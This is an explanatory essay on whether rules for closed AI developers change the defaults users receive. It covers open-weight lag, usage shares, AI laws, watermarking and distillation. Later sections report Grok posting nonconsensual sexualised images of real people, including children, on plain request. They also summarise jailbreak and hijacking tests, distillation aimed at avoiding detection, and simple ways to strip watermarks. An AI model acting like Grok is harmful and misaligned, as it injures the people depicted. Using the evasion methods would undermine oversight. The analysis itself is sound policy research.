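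Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, found much smaller changes across the whole market. He estimated that the act had reduced Chrome's share by 1.8 percentage points and Google's share of searches by 0.56 points. Firefox and Opera, the browsers that gained most, each added less than half a point. These results can be consistent with those of Akesson and colleagues, because a browser with few users can double its users without taking much share from the leader. The Chrome figure also combines Android phones, most of which have Chrome as the default, with iPhones, where it is one of the alternatives.

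The effect on Firefox grew over nearly two years, so it was not just brief curiosity. But Apple and Google were still showing the screens throughout, so the study can't show what would happen if they stopped. Repeal does not look imminent, given the European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026). The study was possible only because Apple and Google showed the required screens only in Europe. If the Brussels effect had spread the screens worldwide, the researchers would have had no unaffected countries for comparison.

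Changing the default itself has moved more people. Turkey stopped Google from requiring phone makers to give its search engine exclusive placement, but did not use a choice screen. Huawei then made the Russian search engine Yandex the default on its phones in Turkey, and about 10 percent of the market moved to Yandex, according to studies that Vasquez Duque reviews. Yandex was already well known there, which probably helped it keep the users it gained.

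### When another firm takes the lead

Microsoft's promise covered one company's browser on one operating system. By May 2012 Chrome had overtaken Internet Explorer in worldwide use, and people were doing more of their browsing on phones. The Commission had to bring a separate case against Google, which it fined €4.34 billion in 2018, and Android users in Europe began to see a choice screen only in 2020. The Digital Markets Act partly fixes this problem, because the Commission can extend it to more firms as they grow.

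The tuner law kept working when the leading firms changed, because US Congress (1962) wrote it to cover any television that a company shipped between states or imported for sale. American manufacturers later lost most of the market to Japanese and Korean companies, whose sets also had UHF tuners. A rule on everything sold in a country can survive a complete change of leading firms if officials can check what people buy. That is fairly easy with televisions arriving at a port and much harder with software that anyone can download from abroad.

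If the rule doesn't apply to the new leading firm, the default survives only if that firm wants it. A newcomer will probably copy a feature that customers like. If customers resent the feature, a newcomer that leaves it out gives them a reason to switch, as Brokat did for the banks that bought its stronger encryption.

### Defaults that people dislike

If a default annoys people every time they encounter it, habit does little to preserve it, because they remove it before they get used to it. Copying by rivals does not help much either, since they don't want the same complaints. The cost of redesign may keep a firm from changing the default for one product cycle, but it is usually small compared with the sales an unpopular feature can lose.

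A single product line protects a default better, because it depends on the firm's costs rather than on users' opinions. The protection lasts as long as a large market keeps its rule and a second version would be expensive to make. Even then, it determines only how the product is sold, and users can still change it. Many owners unplugged the seat-belt interlock that every 1974 car had to have.

Compatibility can protect even a feature that nobody likes, if removing it would cut people off from something they need. But people rarely depend on safeguards in this way. UHF stations needed viewers to have tuners, but roads, garages and other cars worked the same without the interlock.

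Most disliked safeguards depend on the law itself, and on enough enforcement to make removing them troublesome. They are more likely to last when only a minority dislikes them. Most owners of diesel pickups keep the pollution controls that a minority pays to remove, and the standards for new trucks have survived. The seat-belt interlock, by contrast, irritated millions of voters within months, and its mandate did not survive.

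After a rule ends, its effect can last as long as people keep using the products they bought under it, unless they remove the safeguard themselves. For televisions and cars, that can be ten years or more. But a company that updates its software over the internet can end the default for nearly all its users within days.

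## Who gets their AI from the closed developers

Most people who use an AI assistant reach it over the internet, and it runs on computers that its maker controls or rents, so the maker can change what all of them get overnight. A rule on the closed developers could therefore take effect much faster than the UHF tuner law, which reached viewers only as they replaced their televisions. But it would reach only people who get their AI from those developers, directly or through another company's product. The number of people who do so depends heavily on what one counts.

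### How far behind open-weight models are

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) publish the weights of many of their models. The open-weight lag, the time such a model takes to match a closed one, is months. Few customers would want an open-weight model if the lag were years.

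*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index that scores old and new models on the same scale, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days since a closed model that scored at least as high first became publicly available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Among older models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the lag has gone up and down since 2024 without clearly shrinking.

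An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows afterward, because the model doesn't change. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93. To account for this, Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months. It used a lenient rule that treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

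The real lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, used nine tests, two of them with private questions, and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

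The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gives the lag in computer security as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. All these figures compare released models, so they exclude any models that closed developers have built but not released.

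A customer who wants what a leading closed model does today can therefore expect an open-weight model to do roughly the same within a year, and often within a few months. But a substitute can exist for a long time without many people using it, as PGP did.

### Counting people

The closed developers are far ahead in number of users in most of the world. OpenAI has told reporters that over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Google's Gemini had about a billion monthly users in August, a looser measure because it includes anyone who opened Gemini once in the month.

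These totals overstate the number of separate people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that it counts some people twice because they have several accounts or devices. Many people also use both ChatGPT and Gemini. But even if a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users were duplicates, 900 million would remain.

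ChatGPT also kept growing while open-weight models improved. OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users in February, so ChatGPT gained about 300 million in ten months, while many software developers were moving work to open-weight models. Price probably explains part of the difference. Customers choose open-weight models mainly because they are cheap, but about eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing. A free user who left would save no money and would have to find and get used to another app.

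OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so people there use Chinese ones. An American rule on closed developers would not set the defaults for these users. Some of the Chinese assistants, including DeepSeek's, run on models with public weights, but few of their users will ever download a model. A person who opens DeepSeek's app gets whatever DeepSeek has decided to provide, just as a ChatGPT user gets what OpenAI provides.

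### Counting tokens

Companies that put AI into their own products buy it by the token, a unit of text about as long as a word or part of one. They pay for both the tokens they send to a model and the tokens it returns. They can buy directly from the model's developer or through a routing service, which offers hundreds of models through one account. Two of these services, OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, publish figures on which models their customers use.

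In 2025 even these customers mostly stayed with closed models. A study that year by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models had about 80 percent of the use on OpenRouter, although cheaper open models often performed as well. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) put the open-weight share at about a third of tokens by the end of the year, and at about 27 percent on average over the preceding twelve months. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, thought the open-weight share had settled at around 30 percent.

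By mid-2026, open-weight models accounted for 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify. In August, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Vercel's customers changed even faster. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows the open-weight share of tokens rising from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts the share at 36 percent in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record of 62 percent on 22 August and about half over the two months before. The two-month figure looks high beside 36 percent for July. Vercel's monthly reports count only four open-weight developers serving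 their own models, so the two-month figure may also include copies that other companies host.

Since Nagle and Yue's study, open-weight models have become able to do more of the long, multi-step work that companies give to AI agents. According to Vercel, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, released in June and July, were the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of the jobs that had gone to closed models.

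Total use of OpenRouter has also grown, from about 7 trillion tokens a week to 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026, a year later, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026). The three American models among the nine most used processed 19 trillion of those tokens, more than twice what the whole platform had handled in the week a year earlier. American models could therefore lose much of their share while their use grew, and much of the open-weight gain must have been new work.

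### What the routing services leave out

Neither OpenRouter's figures nor Vercel's include the conversations that 1.2 billion people have in ChatGPT. Liu says OpenRouter's figures omit direct sales by AI developers, use through cloud platforms, models that companies run privately, and consumer apps and websites. In late 2025, this missing use was much larger than the sample. OpenRouter handled just over a trillion tokens a day, while a16z says OpenAI alone was selling about 8.6 trillion a day to software developers.

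Routing services also have unusual customers. A company content with one supplier can buy directly from it, so these services attract people who want to compare models and switch between them. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens on Vercel in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months. Models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier processed 81 percent of July's tokens. These customers change models routinely, whereas hardly anyone in the Wi-Fi surveys changed a secure factory setting.

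Some of the traffic missing from the gateway data may go to open-weight models. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for others, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this is twice what OpenAI sold to software developers at the end of March. The two figures are months apart, and OpenAI's sales have probably grown since. Nobody has published the open-weight share of all tokens, and it could be well above or below the share in the gateway data.

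Counting tokens also gives some users far more weight than others. In an invented example, a thousand people each ask a chatbot ten questions a week, and each exchange takes 1,000 tokens. Together they use 10 million tokens a week, but a single programmer whose AI agent rereads a large program at every step could use as many. Kimi K3, which was designed for this sort of work, used about twelve times as many tokens per request on Vercel as the model before it. Open-weight models can therefore account for a large share of tokens even if few people use them.

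### Counting money and tasks

The closed developers still receive far more of customers' spending. Open-weight models processed 36 percent of Vercel's tokens in July but accounted for 8.6 percent of the spending. Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending for 30 percent of the tokens. In programming, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Customers seem to send low-value, repetitive work to open-weight models and pay more where a mistake would be expensive.

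The pattern on OpenRouter is similar but less extreme. Liu reports that Anthropic's Claude models took the largest share of spending on most kinds of task in November. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share of spending on writing code, at 22 percent, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 10 percent. On Vercel, too, the open-weight share of spending more than doubled between June and July, so open-weight models are now being used for some of the expensive work.

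Share of spending, however, overstates the closed developers' share of the work, because they charge more. On Vercel in July, Anthropic's tokens cost on average 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. If two companies each handle a thousand identical requests and one charges four times as much as the other, that company receives 80 percent of the spending for doing half the work.

| What one counts | Sample | Open-weight share |
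|---|---|---|
| Developers who use any open model | Mozilla survey, 2026 | 79% |
| Business customers with one in production | Vercel, June 2026 | about 12% |
| Tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter, late 2025 | about 33% |
| Tokens | Tunguz, OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 69% |
| Tokens | Vercel, July 2026 | 36% |
| Spending | Vercel, July 2026 | 8.6% |

Many of the four-fifths of developers in the first row also used closed models. In the same survey, 71 percent of respondents used closed models, and half used both open and closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it reports that open models reach finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

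For the argument from defaults, the best unit for measuring AI use depends on the harm. If a chatbot harms the person talking to it, the number of people or conversations matters most, and closed developers account for most of both outside China. If the harm comes from work that agents do unattended, the number of tasks would be a better measure, but nobody counts tasks across the whole market, and tokens and spending are rough substitutes.

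Which company counts as the leader also depends on the unit of measurement. OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, but Anthropic's models have the top score on Raschka's index and receive most of the spending on Vercel. A rule written for the firm with the most capable models could miss the firm that most people use.

### The company that builds the app

Many of the tokens that companies buy go into answers for ordinary people. When someone asks a question in a shopping app or has a note-taking program summarise a meeting, the company that built the app has chosen the model, and the user usually doesn't know which one it is.

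On Vercel, developers can switch models by changing one line of code. In July, Google's share of the tokens in personal-assistant apps fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Some of this may reflect the growth of apps that already used DeepSeek. The rest is probably due to companies switching their apps to a cheaper supplier while their users carried on as before, since so many users are unlikely to have come to prefer a Chinese model in the same month.

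These users fit the argument from defaults, because they keep what they get. But a rule on closed developers stops protecting them once the app's builder switches to an open-weight model, and they have no way of knowing. In the formula, *s*, the share of ordinary users' harm that passes through the bound firms' products, can therefore fall without any user making a choice. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, and DeepSeek gained most from that fall. But *s* could also rise again. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens in August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which gives some builders a reason to consider other models.

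Several companies can shape what an app's user receives. The developer trains the model, and a hosting company may run it. The app's builder writes the instructions that the model gets with every question, and may add filters or retrain the model. Fireworks, a hosting company, claims that more than 95 percent of its traffic comes from models specialised on its customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. Retraining can change a model's safeguards as well as its skills, so two apps that use the same open-weight model may respond quite differently to a dangerous request.

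Hosting makes open-weight models easier to regulate than Lessig's account of open code would suggest. No single company controls a copy on someone's own computer, but the strongest models need more hardware than most people or firms want to manage. Developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure costs as a problem more often than anything else, and Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them. A hosted model and the app each have an identifiable company behind them, with customers, invoices and usually an address in a country that can regulate it. If a law covers only the original developer and not these companies, their users could lose a safeguard.

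The builder's interests matter here as much as the bank's did with overdrafts. A shop that uses an assistant to answer questions about deliveries gains nothing if the assistant will also discuss weapons or flirt with customers, so the shop will probably keep the model's restrictions or add more. A company that earns money from long, intimate conversations may want to loosen those restrictions. It also decides whether its users can choose to keep a safeguard, and if they can, it controls the screen where they choose.

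## Which duties on AI developers change what users receive

By December 2026, AI developers had legal duties in California, the European Union and China, and laws in New York and Illinois were about to take effect. Most of the American duties concern what a firm documents, whom it informs and who checks its work. A few laws instead require a feature in the product, such as a hidden mark in AI-generated images. Rules can change what users get by default only if they apply to the product itself, or if rules about paperwork lead firms to change it.

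### Duties on the firm

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. In April, Braidwood, who heads a company that publishes a guide to these laws, estimated that the law covers roughly five to eight developers.

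New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, which was the part aimed most directly at the product. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and requires yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 has no such requirement, but in September the state adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

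A company could meet the terms of the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 without changing a model. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

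The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to regulating the product. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signing is the simplest way to show compliance. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, hold back any model that exceeds that level, and build in safeguards such as filters on the model's answers. Each developer still chooses its own safeguards, so two signatories can ship models with quite different defaults.

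None of these laws exempts a powerful model because its weights are public, and the AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe. But the thresholds leave out some important followers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, but Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. If that revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it will first pass the $500 million threshold in 2028.

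Followers also publish few safety results unless a law requires them to. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results published by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately, and because the count goes back to 2021, it includes many models too weak to raise safety concerns.

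### The case for regulating the firm

A law that produces only documents can still be worth having. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on advanced AI should regulate large developers, such as firms that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than particular models or uses.

One reason to base rules on companies rather than models is that the features of models change too fast. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly, so legislators can follow it more easily.

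The other reason is that a rule about models would not cover dangers inside the firm, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of a law like SB 53, at least for now, is to help the public and officials understand risks that experts still dispute. They say little about what users get by default. They mention systems that hundreds of millions of people use, but their concern is that one successful attack on such a system could cause failures across the economy. On their view, SB 53 could succeed without changing the model users get, as long as officials learned something from it and acted on what they learned.

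They acknowledge that regulating the largest firms would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. On how to regulate the other firms, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that limits on possessing models would work without close cooperation between governments. This regulatory gap matters more than it may have seemed in 2025, because open-weight models are months behind the frontier. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which a law regulating the largest firms would cover.

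### How paperwork could reach the product

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company commits in its plan to adding certain filters to any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. If its tests show that a new model could do this, releasing the model without those filters would break the law.

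A developer's safety plan can change what users receive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, including classifiers that check conversations for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It added them because its own policy required them once it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. Every user got the classifiers by default. No law made Anthropic adopt the policy, so the case only shows how SB 53 might work.

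SB 53 also lets developers revise their plans, as long as they publish the change and a reason for it. A company that finds a safeguard expensive can therefore commit to less in its next plan. There is little evidence so far that state laws regulating developers have changed any released model, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The Illinois audits may eventually help, because an auditor who compares the plan with the model can notice a missing filter that customers would not.

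### Duties on the product

Four sets of rules tell companies what to put in front of users.

| Rule | In force | Who must comply | What users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for the marks on older systems | Providers of any size in the EU market | A hidden mark in AI-made text, images, audio and video |
| California's SB 942, as amended by SB 1000 | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September | Anyone who produces a generator open to Californians | A hidden mark in images, audio and video, and a free tool to check for it |
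| China's labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Visible labels and hidden marks, including on text |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots in California | Notices that the chatbot is not human, and break reminders for minors |

SB 942 originally applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. It required companies to let users add a visible label to their pictures and to put a hidden mark in every picture, whether or not the user asked. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the user threshold and the optional label but kept the default hidden mark.

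In China, AI-generated pictures carry a visible label by default, but users can ask the provider for one without it if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. The provider must keep a log of this for at least six months. China also bans tools for removing the marks. California has no such ban, according to HaystackID's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50*, so these tools remain legal to distribute there.

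Article 50 and SB 942 cover open-weight generators as well as closed ones. From January 2027, California will also bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that leave out the marks, according to The Build's *SB 1000*. A site that distributes weights could have to remove a model if someone has stripped its marks. Under SB 1000, a licensee who strips the marks has 96 hours after a warning to restore them or stop using the model. But the original developer only has to act against licensees it can identify, and it has no duty to look for them. Somebody who downloads the weights anonymously and runs them at home will probably never get a warning.

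SB 243 avoids this problem because it binds whoever offers the chatbot, so an app's builder can't escape it by switching from Claude to Kimi. Every operator needs a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. A teenager who gives a false age may never see the reminder. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed further chatbot laws by mid-September 2026.

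### How a hidden mark works

The simplest mark is a signed record, attached to the file, of which system made the picture and when. Many apps discard these records when they compress an upload, and a screenshot does not copy them. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture itself.

Text has no spare pixels to alter, so a text watermark works through the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a well-known version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

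1. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The software makes green tokens slightly more likely. If only one word makes sense, the model still uses it.
3. Anyone with the key can later repeat the division for each token and count the greens.

Ordinary writing should be about half green. For a text of *T* tokens with *g* greens, the test is how far the count lies above half, measured in standard deviations:

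*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4)

A 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a *z* of 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If someone rewords the text until only 115 tokens are green, *z* falls to 2.1, which about one in 50 unmarked texts would reach. A teacher who used 2.1 as the cut-off for 500 honest essays would wrongly accuse about ten students. A text a quarter as long with the original proportion of green tokens would also score only 2.1. The watermark therefore works best on long, unedited passages.

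Watermarks suit a rule aimed at people who use AI output as they receive it. A student who pastes in an essay unread, or someone who shares a fake photo without thinking, will usually leave the mark in. A propagandist can run the text through another model or use a generator that adds no mark. Users of open-weight models may not need a second tool, because the software that adds the mark runs on their own machines. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) noted that the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could be disabled by deleting one line of code.

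Marks can also mislead. If people come to expect them on AI-made pictures, they may trust an unmarked fake more. HaystackID cites forensics specialist Brandon Epstein, who warns that a missing record proves nothing, since many systems still don't add one.

### Who adds the marks

Most image generators did not meet the EU's standard before it took effect. In *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used generators and judged that 38 percent had adequate watermarking.

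The law seems to have prompted some of the other providers to act. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers in August 2026 and found that some had promised to watermark their output only after the Californian and European rules took effect. Seven of the 13 had no public tool for checking the marks, apparently in breach of the law. Among the other six, only one provider's tool correctly recognised every image from its own generator. HaystackID cites reports that images from Midjourney, a popular generator, had no detectable mark when the Californian law took effect. These tests took place in the first weeks of the new rules, and nobody has repeated them since Europe's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December.

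A hidden mark in an AI-generated image or video helps viewers only if someone checks for it. In March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the test images and videos from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Other combinations of platform and generator did worse. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* audited more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and called the results "inconsistent and often underwhelming". From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for the marks and tell users about them. Until then, a developer can comply fully with the law without changing what users see.

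### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a working text watermark before any law required one. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and that, by internal estimates, it was 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages. OpenAI had not released it. In an April 2023 survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival did not.

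They might not have done so, especially over a mark they could not see. Google later tested its own text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. That test measured whether the watermark made the writing worse, but many of OpenAI's users presumably objected to getting caught using AI, and a better watermark makes that worry stronger.

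OpenAI's other reasons were that translating the text or having another model reword it could defeat the mark, and that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language. Still, the survey question shows the risk of acting alone, which is that users who dislike the mark can move to a competitor. A rule that binds all the large suppliers removes the easiest alternatives for those users, and Article 50 now does this for text in Europe. The Californian law would not have helped OpenAI, because it does not cover text.

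### Whether followers inherit a leader's defaults

A rule on closed developers would affect more users if the developers that follow them copied their models' safeguards as well as their capabilities. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could in principle transfer both.

On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) details the charge, which includes a platform designed to avoid detection and Nvidia servers reached through Thailand. The German broadcaster DW reported that by February Anthropic had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, some through hundreds of fake accounts. China's commerce ministry said the accusation had no factual basis and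 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Outsiders can't check the central claim from what the government has said, though distillation of some kind is common. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios praising legitimate distillation.

If Moonshot did copy Claude, it did not necessarily copy Claude's refusals. A refusal is a piece of text, so a model can learn it like any other answer. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that when Meta's LLaMA was trained to follow instructions, including a few hundred safe replies written by GPT-3.5, about 3 percent of the training examples, made it much safer. However, a developer copying another model gets its refusals only by asking it dangerous questions and keeping the answers, and a developer that wants a model that is better at programming will ask about programming.

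Distillation can even weaken safeguards that a model already has. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Meta and Alibaba on the outputs of its R1 model. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that such distilled models were less safe than the safety-trained versions of the models they started from.

A model might also pick up another model's dispositions by training on text unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues produced this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) by making one model fond of owls and training a second on number sequences the first had written. The second model came to prefer owls too. But the effect largely disappeared when the two had started from different base models, so Kimi is unlikely to pick up Claude's caution this way.

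Some of a closed model's safeguards sit outside the model, such as classifiers that block requests. A blocked request gives a distiller no useful answer to train on, so the copy may lack the skill without learning to refuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's blocking of advanced cyberattack requests is one reason Kimi is weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best models succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

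Kimi's low score would be expected if Anthropic's filters had limited what Moonshot could copy. But GLM-5.2 scored even lower on the same test, and Chinese open-weight models generally trail in computer security, so the filters may have had nothing to do with it. Even if they did, they would only delay Moonshot, which could train the missing skill by other means. Its model would then have the skill without an inherited tendency to refuse requests to use it.

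### What open and closed models refuse by default

The newest official comparison of safeguards is CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, even when testers used jailbreaks that circulate online. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser engine but stated no bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

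*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a paper by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, found a similar gap in a separate test. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Only a few closed models had the strongest safeguards, so keeping a model's weights private does not by itself make it cautious.

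For someone who uses AI to read email or manage a calendar, a model's resistance to hijacking may matter more than its refusals. In a hijacking attack, instructions hidden in a message make the model act for the attacker, even though the user has done nothing wrong. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models. A company behind the leaders can evidently improve this safeguard without a law requiring it, perhaps because its customers want it.

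CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, which is how users would get them from a company that simply downloaded and ran the weights. The results therefore compare two real defaults, but they may not describe Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test, or apps whose host or builder has added filters.

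## AI harms that arise in ordinary use

The fourth premise is that enough of the harm comes from people who make no special effort to avoid safeguards. Two AI harms fit this premise unusually well. One is sexualised pictures of real people, at least after a chatbot on a large social network began making them on request. The other is the harm a chatbot can do to someone in distress who opened the app they always use.

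### A free tool reaches X

Tools that "undress" people in photographs existed for years before 2026. Developers built them on open image models, and websites offered them to anyone who could upload a picture. In October 2025 ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Getting a fake nude of a colleague was easy, but a person had to know that such sites existed, go to one, and find somewhere to post the result.

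Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network under the same ownership. In late December 2025, any user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the new picture publicly in the same thread, for free. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 pictures from the week beginning 25 December. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people, and that 53 percent of the pictures showed someone in minimal clothing. Plain requests worked, so users did not have to trick the system.

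Demand for Grok's images jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. This fourteenfold increase includes all images, sexual or not.

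The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It put the share at 41 percent or more, which implies at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in all. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed about 65 percent as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. Its count included images of men and children, and its definition of sexualised included swimwear and underwear.

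The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

### Comparing Grok with the specialist sites

In the most quoted count, which covered 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. This fits the Times's nine-day estimate, which works out at roughly 8,300 an hour.

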